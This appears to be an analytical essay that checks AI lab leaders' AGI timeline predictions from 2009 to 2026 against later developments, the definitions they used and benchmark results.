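Legg does not seem to have lowered his bar for AGI to make his forecast come true. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Legg said that it was too early to say so and that he doubted Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. He took this position even though he had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came.

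### What an unchanged date is worth

Repeating the same date for 15 years requires growing optimism, because each year without AGI should lower the chance that it arrives by that date unless other news raises it.

Legg's blog post of December 2011 makes it possible to estimate by how much. He described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. If the curve starts on the day he posted it, its peak is 13 years away (2025) and its mean is 16 years away (2028). For a log-normal curve, the variance of the logarithm is two-thirds of ln(mean ÷ peak):

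σ² = ⅔ × ln(16 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.138

The median is the peak multiplied by e^σ², or 13 × 1.15 ≈ 14.9 years, which falls at the end of 2026. Legg's 2011 forecast therefore gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by then.

Someone who adopted that curve in 2011 and learned nothing afterwards except that AGI hadn't arrived would, by the end of 2025, have given it a 25% chance of arriving before 2028, or 36% by the end of 2028. Legg still said 50%. By late November 2026 they would have given it 15% before 2028, and Legg said 65%. He evidently thought recent progress was much stronger evidence for AGI than AGI's absence so far was against it.

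Legg's record is unusual evidence because he chose his date before he had a laboratory to fund and more than a decade before ChatGPT. Neither fundraising nor excitement about chatbots can explain his choice, but either could have influenced most other forecasts of near-term AGI from the labs.

There are reasons not to make too much of Legg's repeated forecast. His statements are all one forecast of one event. He has helped run an AGI laboratory since 2010 and now has a reputation for consistency to protect. People also remember his forecast partly because it still looks plausible. Interviewers today would not ask someone about a 2009 prediction that AGI would arrive by 2015.

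Most forecasters who follow the evidence would probably also move their dates at least a little. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, is a useful comparison. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) compared his 2015 forecast with a new one, and Irpan (2024) revised it again.

| Chance of AGI | Irpan in 2015 | In 2020 | In 2024 |
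|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

His early date moved by 17 years, while his late date stayed the same. He had become much less willing to rule out AGI soon, but he wasn't convinced that it was near. He admitted that the size of the 2020 change was based on a gut feeling.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

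Between 2019 and 2022, many people in the field found a new reason to take early dates seriously. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size. They trained many models to predict the next word of a text and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the models predict. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of text or the computing power. For computing power *C*, the relationship was roughly

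loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cut it by about 29%. These regularities became known as scaling laws.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the predicted trend. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, with no further training.

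Sutskever had argued in 2017 that faster hardware would help researchers find the missing algorithm. The scaling laws suggested that they might already have it. Irpan describes this as the hypothesis that scaling is enough for AGI, because many problems that look hard will disappear as models grow. On that view, a forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive by estimating future spending and chip speeds and working out how large the models will be.

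The weak point is inferring ability from loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected GPT-3's test results at eight model sizes to larger models, but noted that scaling laws don't directly forecast these results because the tasks differ from next-word prediction. There is also no curve linking good test scores to the ability to do everything a person can do. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern (2020) took scaling very seriously but still left the outcome for the 2020s open, asking "sigmoid or singularity?" A sigmoid is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens out.

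Kaplan saw "no compelling blockers at all" to human-level AI, but his slides also list reasons for doubt, including that developers might run short of text to train on. He acknowledged that he might simply be crazy. He thought the best objection was that if AI could automate knowledge work in about five years, its share of the economy should already be much larger.

### What lab leaders had said by 2022

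In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, claimed that the previous two years had gone about as staff at the leading labs had expected. The commenter wrote that these people thought AGI would come "roughly in the second half of the 20's" and "totally called all this stuff". The commenter was recalling four statements, by Kaplan, Altman, Hassabis and Legg, without sources to hand.

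The record of Legg's prediction is the easiest to confirm. His 2009 post gives dates in the second half of the 2020s, but he was writing about supercomputers and the brain, and did not foresee anything much like GPT-3.

The commenter recalled Kaplan saying something in a question session about the scaling laws paper. Kaplan's slides show that around 2021 his standard talk had the neutral title "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision". He renamed it "Human Level AI by 2030?" later, probably after the comment, since the slides discuss Claude, which Anthropic released in March 2023. He has since moved his date forward, to two or three years away, in an interview with Azhar, in *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?*

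Altman's view is known mainly through other people's notes. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) announced a question session with him for 5 September 2021. An attendee wrote, in notes that appear to come from that session, that Altman gave a 50% chance of AGI in the first half of the 2030s, "bit further out than others at OpenAI". Another attendee remembered him talking about AI that transforms the economy, and explicitly not about AI that can do anything a human can. A third thought the notes badly misrepresented him.

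If the notes are right, Altman expected AGI later than the comment implies. The comment may describe his colleagues better. If so, some of them had probably moved their dates earlier since the staff vote, but the notes don't record how many colleagues he meant or what years they had in mind.

The only source the commenter offered for Hassabis was "maybe" something in an interview. Hassabis's best-known forecasts of AGI within about a decade date from 2023 and later.

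So the claim about dates has one clear source out of four. Even if these people did foresee the progress, that is harder to use as evidence for their dates. The commenter said that Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had also foreseen it but expected AGI to take about 30 years. If people with early and late dates predicted the same advances, those advances do little to show whose dates are right.

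## 2023 and 2024: predictions of AGI within two to five years

ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 gave the heads of AI labs a much larger audience, and over the next two years interviewers regularly asked them when AGI would arrive. Few of them made a forecast, in interviews or essays, that could have been proven wrong by December 2026, although people tend to remember their answers as "two to five years".

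| Speaker and date | Target | Wording | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, May 2023 | AGI | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | May 2033 | Open |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Seems like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | "could happen in two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Arguably met |
| Kokotajlo, November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% | About November 2027 | Open |
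| Hassabis, February 2024 | "AGI-like systems" | "wouldn't be surprised" | February 2034 | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "my guess", "probably" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed on the ordinary reading |
| Schulman, May 2024 | AGI, in a hypothetical | "could be two or three years" | May 2026 to May 2027 | Open |
| Schulman, May 2024 | AI replaces him in his job | "maybe five years", as a median | May 2029 | Open |
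| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Open |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "possible", but "may take longer" | March 2030 at the earliest | Open |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" | None | Can't be judged |
| Altman, early November 2024 | AGI has come and gone | "I think" | November 2029 | Open |
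| Altman, November 2024 | AGI | Named it when asked what excited him about 2025 | End of 2025, if it was a forecast | Wrong, if it was a forecast |

Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he published his essay. The others were all working at a lab or running one.

### Amodei's two targets

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought that within two or three years someone might talk to a model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". In his view, the main thing that could prevent this was a deliberate slowdown for safety.

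He added that such a model might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. A lab wants to speed up the work of its thousand best experts, and a system that is merely better than the average person may not help them much. Companies also take time to work out how to use a chatbot in their business.

He was right if "basically like" refers to competence, since by August 2026 chatbots could discuss almost any subject at the level of an educated adult. Patel took him to mean something stricter, a Turing test for an educated person, and in an hour a careful questioner could find the odd mistakes that models still make.

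A few minutes earlier Amodei had been bolder. He listed several other thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and matching the average person's productivity, and said, "I suspect they will all come within a few years." If he meant within a few years of 2023, he was too optimistic or nearly so. But he may have meant within a few years of one another, in which case he wasn't predicting when the first would come.

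Amodei gave no odds for his prediction about the hour-long conversation. Later in the interview, he discussed the odds of another prediction, which he had just made to the US Senate, that AI could enable large-scale bioterrorism in the same two or three years. He said that this wasn't 100% and "could be 50-50". When Amodei says "two or three years", he probably doesn't mean it as a confident forecast.

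Amodei's target was much higher in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, more skillfully than the best humans, and work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

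He addressed the date in one sentence, saying that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then put the question aside and assumed, for the essay, that it would come reasonably soon.

"As early as 2026" gives only the earliest date, so the sentence would be true if powerful AI arrived in 2026, 2031 or 2060, and only an arrival before 2026 could have contradicted it. He gave no probability for 2026 itself. As of December 2026, AI systems meet parts of his definition, such as proving unsolved theorems, but not all of it.

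Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has also moved, from some time in 2026 to early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, fifteen months after the first essay, he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Between the two essays, in February 2025, he did make a testable prediction, that AI would amount to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

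Other writers restated Amodei's 2024 sentence more firmly. Fast Company (2024) kept "as early as" but described the subject as superintelligence and said that Amodei called it "strong AI", a term he hadn't used. Lockwood, in a list of lab leaders' dates, wrote that Amodei "expects" superintelligence as early as 2026. "Expects" suggests a probability above 50%, while the original "could come" could fit a probability of 10%.

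Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 and said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin would be reasonable for a twenty-year forecast, but his 2023 forecast was for only two or three years, so an error of two years could have doubled the wait.

### Altman's few thousand days

In September 2024, Altman wrote in an essay on his website that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). He added that it might take longer. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, the range is about five and a half to almost fourteen years from the essay, or March 2030 to June 2038.

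VentureBeat converted one thousand days, rather than a few thousand, into 2.7 years and remarked that this was much sooner than the five years most experts expected. That reading would put superintelligence in June 2027, almost three years before the earliest date that "a few thousand" normally allows. The start-up investor Y Combinator, introducing its *How To Build The Future* interview with Altman, wrote that he had "predicted" superintelligence was "just a few thousand days away", omitting both "possible" and "may take longer".

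Altman's phrase hardly changed OpenAI's earlier timeline, though counting in days made it sound shorter. According to Lockwood's list, OpenAI had said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, or by May 2033. Three thousand days after Altman's essay is December 2032.

The remark about 2025 comes from the Y Combinator interview, released in November 2024. At the end, the host, Garry Tan, asked, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" Altman answered "AGI" and then said he was even more excited about having a child.

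Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year*, took this to suggest that AGI would arrive "within the next calendar year". The reading is natural, since the question was about 2025, the child was due that year, and Altman answered at once and didn't correct himself.

But earlier in the same interview he had said that although OpenAI basically knew what to do, building AGI would still "take a while" and require a huge amount of work. He had also described OpenAI's five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents that carry out long tasks, innovators that can do a scientist's work, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. He thought OpenAI had reached the second level that year. So he was probably naming what he was working towards, not predicting AGI within fourteen months.

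Al-Sibai also reported that a few days earlier, on the podcast 20VC, Altman had imagined people in five years saying that "the AGI moment came and went", and had predicted that society would have changed surprisingly little. This statement got much less attention than his one-word answer to Tan, but it is more useful because it has a deadline, November 2029, and implies that he thought AGI by then was more likely than not.

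### Schulman and Hassabis

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the creation of ChatGPT, gave his "two or three years" in answer to a hypothetical question. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024, Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the following year. Schulman replied that he didn't think it would, but that the conversation was still useful, and then that it "could be two or three years instead". He was adjusting the scenario to make it more plausible. He had already described AGI in the next year or so as coming "way sooner than expected".

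When Patel said that OpenAI should plan for the possibility of AGI very soon, Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable. He came closest to a forecast at the end, when Patel asked for his median date for AI replacing him in his job and he said "maybe five years". That gives roughly even odds by May 2029. His job was AI research, which is a demanding target but not the same as AGI, because a system could do his research and still be unable to do many other kinds of work.

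The episode's title was more definite. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, lists the title as "Reasoning, RLHF, & Plan for 2027 AGI" and one chapter as "Plan for AGI 2025". Schulman hadn't offered a plan for either year. When Patel pressed him on what the labs would be waiting for if they agreed to pause, he said he didn't have a good answer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious of the lab leaders. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023, he said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). Fox Business mentioned the decade only in the body of its article, *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here in "a few years"*. A reader who saw only the headline would have expected AGI by about 2026.

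The following February, Hassabis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no specific numbers because there were too many unknowns. He said that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as a twenty-year project in 2010 and that he believed they were on track, which points to 2030. He also said he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within the next decade (by 2034). It is hard to attach a probability to this, because people can be unsurprised by things they consider fairly unlikely.

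In February 2025, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* made the broader complaint that tech leaders were still saying great advances were a few years away, as they had when ChatGPT came out. It argued that a few years is near enough to be exciting but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the promise by then.

The complaint is only partly fair to Amodei and Hassabis, the two people it quotes at most length. Amodei said "two or three years" in August 2023 about AI that would seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation. He gave the same estimate in January 2025, but this time for AI that gradually gets better than people "at almost everything". Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", a shorter upper limit than he had given before.

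A forecaster can also keep saying "four years away" without contradicting themselves. If they think AGI has a 16% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance of getting through four years without it is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so their median date is four years away. If a year passes without AGI and their estimate doesn't change, the median is still four years away. They can't do this indefinitely, because by their own estimate the chance of twelve years without AGI is only 0.84¹², or about 12%, and by then they should suspect that 16% was too high.

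### Musk and the end of 2025

Musk gives dates more readily than anyone else here, and usually hedges them with "probably" or "I think". In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI was on the way to being "vastly smarter than humans" and that he thought the time frame was "less than five years from now". He said this meant things would get "unstable or weird", not that everything would go to hell. He wasn't a lab insider at the time, because he had left OpenAI and not yet founded xAI.

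The Independent reported Musk's prediction as a claim that AI could overtake humans by 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) reported it as a claim that AI would. Musk was wrong on either version, although "overtake" is a lower bar than "vastly smarter", and "by 2025" could mean the start of the year, while his five years ran until July 2025.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, by then running xAI, told Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". His 2020 prediction had also given 2025, but for a more capable AI.

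Musk also predicted, in the same sentence, that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Fortune (2024) reported this as a prediction that AI would be smarter than every human on earth, but Musk was talking about a total, which could grow large simply because companies had installed many chips. The article did warn that his forecasts are often premature, citing self-driving cars and flights to Mars.

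| When | Target | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed; delay ratio at least 1.3 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed on the ordinary reading; delay ratio at least 1.5 |
| April 2024 | AI's total "sentient compute" exceeds all humans' | April 2029 | Open |
| January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
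| August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared Musk's predictions from April 2024 and August 2026 and concluded that Musk had "quietly" moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and says that Musk never responded. Musk's silence doesn't prove much, since he may have had other reasons to ignore the offers. But a bet would have required them to agree on what "smarter" means, and without one they can still disagree about whether the predictions came true.

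Marcus considers the 2025 prediction clearly wrong. He argues that AI still makes things up and can't write a prize-worthy novel. In late 2024, he had proposed ten challenges for AI to Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI. Ordinary people could meet some of them. By Marcus's count in September 2026, AI had met approximately none.

If "smarter than any one human" refers to breadth, Musk would have been predicting something that had already happened, because a model that knew more facts than any one person would have qualified years earlier. His defenders could use this reading to argue that he was roughly on time, since no single person at the end of 2025 could answer hard questions in as many fields as the best models, and an AI system had already beaten every team at the world's top university programming contest.

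His own later statements are the best reason to count it as a miss. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than the next. He is unlikely to have predicted this if he thought it had happened in 2025. Marcus's comparison with the August prediction is less exact, because doing "anything digital" at a superhuman level is a different and probably harder target. The August prediction is also easier to check, since a single computer task that people still do better at the end of 2027 would refute it.

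### Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Elsewhere in the essay he made the stronger claim that the world was "on course for AGI by 2027", though he said the error bars were large.

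He extrapolated from OpenAI's progress over four years from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He attributed this progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and techniques that let a model make better use of its existing capabilities. All three were still improving steadily, so he expected a similar jump in the next four years.

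The trends in computing power and efficiency were well measured. The comparison to school years is looser because models' abilities are so uneven, and the measurements don't show that one more jump is enough to replace a researcher. But Aschenbrenner named a job and a year, so it should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether he was right.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts from these years are the easiest to score, because he gave odds and has said openly when he changed his mind.

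| When | Target | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021, before joining OpenAI | AGI | 2030 |
| November 2023, at OpenAI | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2027 |
| April 2025, at the AI Futures Project | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that a lab would sooner keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |

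The 2021 figure is Kokotajlo's own recollection from 2023. In 2021 he wrote a story about how AI might develop up to 2026, and he noted afterwards that events in it were moving faster than his forecast and heading for very capable AI by 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. By 2023 he thought that AGI would probably come a little sooner than he had expected. When someone asked how his dates compared with those of the average OpenAI employee, he replied that he didn't know enough to say, although he worked there and was thinking hard about the question.

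Kokotajlo gave the November 2023 forecast in a written debate with Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. All three estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. They were forecasting the same event, so the gap couldn't come from different definitions of AGI, as gaps between forecasts often do.

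Many people take *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in April 2025, as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that its members' medians were somewhat later. The medians can be later than the most likely year because these forecasts, like Legg's, have a long tail of late dates.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his date was now around 2030. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved his date for automating a lab's software engineering more than a year earlier, partly because new models had done well on tests of how long a task AI can complete. Automating software engineering is a different milestone from AGI, so the last two rows of the table can't be compared directly.

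Kokotajlo's predicted date has moved from 2030 to 2027, then to 2028 and back to 2030. These changes don't by themselves count against him, because a forecaster should respond to new evidence and shouldn't be able to tell beforehand which way the forecast will move. If he had known in 2023 that he would say 2030 two years later, he should have said 2030 then. Each date came with a stated probability or a median that a scorer can test separately. Musk's date for AI smarter than any one human has only moved later, and he didn't mention the old date when he gave the new one.

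## 2025 and 2026: what happened when the first deadlines came

In 2025 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made three forecasts about AI at work, each with a deadline less than a year away. None was about AGI, but all three deadlines have passed, so the forecasts offer a quick test of the same people's judgement.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived on time; the change in output mostly did not |
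| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | June to September 2025 | Roughly right at Anthropic, by his account; wrong for code in general |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, on OpenAI's definition and its own measurements |

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that in "three to six months" the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it.

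At a conference that October, he said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. If he was right, the delay ratio at those companies was at most about 1.2, counting from the later date. But Anthropic sells a coding tool, and outsiders couldn't check the figure.

Other companies were well behind. Google's parent company told investors in February 2026 that coding agents wrote about half of its code, so Google had not reached 90% five months after the later deadline. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing "most of the code at major AI companies". This claim is weaker than his forecast because "most" could mean 55% and AI companies employ a small fraction of the world's programmers.

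The result also depends on what counts as code. An agent may generate a thousand lines for an experiment and delete them an hour later. AI's share is higher if those lines count than if only the code in finished products does. The forecast was wrong on the ordinary reading, in which "the code" means code in general.

Even if AI did write 90% of code, programmers' output would rise by less than it seems. If writing code takes up 40% of a programmer's time and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the programmer saves 36% of the week and can do about 1.6 times as much work, not ten times.

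### Agents in the workforce

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", no outcome could strictly have proved him wrong, so a fairer test is whether both things happened.

The first prediction came true. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and other companies soon sold similar products. The best evidence against the second is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the habits of the company's own researchers. The median researcher, ranked by use, was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents' total running time didn't overtake the researchers' total working time until June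 2026. If that marks the change Altman had in mind, the delay ratio at his own laboratory was about 1.4, and most companies are slower to adopt AI than OpenAI is.

Altman has since conceded part of this. In an August 2026 interview, he said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, but had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up. He admitted that he still goes through his email and copies and pastes by hand, although OpenAI's own agent, Codex, could do it for him.

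### The research intern

Altman's forecast of a research intern did better. On a livestream in October 2025, he said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened this definition at the last minute. Six months earlier, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern as handling tasks that take a person a few days.

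However, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Its most striking measurement is that its research staff now use 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Four agents trying the same fix in parallel would raise the figure without getting four times as much done.

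The success rates are more informative, and OpenAI found that they rose for tasks of several lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks lasting a few days probably need even more help. Interns need supervision too, so this is compatible with the definition, and the forecast deserves to count as correct. It was an easier kind of forecast, though, because Altman's own staff were working to make it come true. He called the two goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

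### What AI can do in December 2026

**Software.** METR, an outside evaluator, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best models had passed three hours by April at 80% reliability, a much stricter standard. Most forecasters hadn't expected that until the end of the year. In October Todd thought models were on track to reach six hours by the end of December.

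In OpenAI's research, agents now write code, fix infrastructure and monitor experiments. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the agents' output.

AI has gone furthest beyond ordinary human ability in mathematics. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years. By then AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

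**Unfamiliar tasks.** The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI agent in a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a score of 100% with the same model, after adding a permanent memory and a second program that redirected the agent when it got stuck in a loop. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected within hours that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, so its score didn't count as 100% on the benchmark. The episode still suggests that some of a model's weaknesses come from the software around it, which developers can improve quickly.

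Robots are well behind on physical work. In July 2026 Altman said they would have their "ChatGPT moment", when the technology reaches the general public, in two to three years (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). That would be 2028 or 2029, and ChatGPT itself was far from human level when it became popular.

**Jobs and output.** AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and by October 2026 it had not had a large effect on total employment or GDP, according to Todd. Those totals would be hard to reconcile with machines already *doing* most of the world's valuable work, though they can hide losses in particular occupations.

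### Which definitions of AGI this meets

| Definition | Status in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Disputed, probably not met | Agents still need frequent help with tasks that take a day |
| HLMI: every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not met | Physical work alone rules it out |
| Minimal AGI: the cognitive things people can typically do | Not met, in Legg's judgement | Abilities are still uneven |
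| Anthropic's "powerful AI": Nobel-level across most disciplines | Partly met | Strong in mathematics, unproven in most other fields |

People at the labs seriously disagree about only one of the four definitions, the Charter's. Someone who thinks AI meets it can argue that "outperform" refers to ability, and that employment figures show only how slowly companies reorganise. Altman's remarks about inertia support this argument. But inertia can't explain the results at OpenAI, whose researchers know how to use agents, have almost unlimited access to them and want them to succeed. If those researchers still have to correct the agents in over half of successful day-length tasks, the systems are not yet "highly autonomous" as the Charter requires.

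### Whether any laboratory says AGI has arrived

No major laboratory has formally declared it, although OpenAI's leaders have come close several times and then qualified what they said.

Earlier in 2026, Altman told *Forbes*, "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

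Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". At the September launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

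Brockman also said that the term "AGI" no longer triggers anything in a contract. OpenAI can therefore talk about an "AGI era" without committing itself to anything. Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI would have had legal consequences, so both companies had a reason to care about the exact test.

Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the AI labs, told investors in August that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks." Achieving general intelligence only for many tasks is close to a contradiction.

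In November, a video clip spread in which Altman appeared to announce AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) reports that the clip left out the context. An interviewer had asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Altman answered that, as with AGI, there was no sharp line between having and not having it. When asked about AI improving itself without human supervision, he said "absolutely not".

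### Have the dates moved?

| Leader | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Maybe within a decade (2033); on track for about 2030 | "Probably a handful of years" | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) | Closer |
| Altman | AGI come and gone by November 2029 | "Very surprised" if no model can do things people can't by 2030 | End of 2026, as reported in August | Closer |
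| Legg | 50% by 2028 | 50% by 2028 | 65% before 2028 | Slightly closer |
| Amodei | "As early as 2026" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Likely if scaling continues "a year or two longer" | Later |
| Musk | Around the end of 2025 | | End of 2026 or 2027 | Later |

Hassabis has changed his mind the most clearly. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In May 2023 his outer limit was ten years, so that limit has moved from mid-2033 to late 2029, about three and a half years earlier. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so the earlier date doesn't come from choosing an easy target.

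Altman's date is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) quoted his remark about 2030, which described what AI would do but did not use the word AGI. The following August, 新智元 reported that he had given the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. It did not quote his words, so the report may have left out any qualifier he used, such as "probably" or "could". Less than a month remains, and the deadline may pass without a clear result because Altman now says AGI has no sharp line.

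Altman's most recent statements give no date. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. But in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the same conversation, he says that he can't confidently predict even 2029. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks change is so fast that forecasting has become useless. Neither makes a prediction that can be checked, and nor does his claim a few days earlier, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

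Amodei's expected date for powerful AI slipped by roughly six to fifteen months in the fifteen months after March 2025. That March, Anthropic expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which implies mid-2027 to mid-2028.

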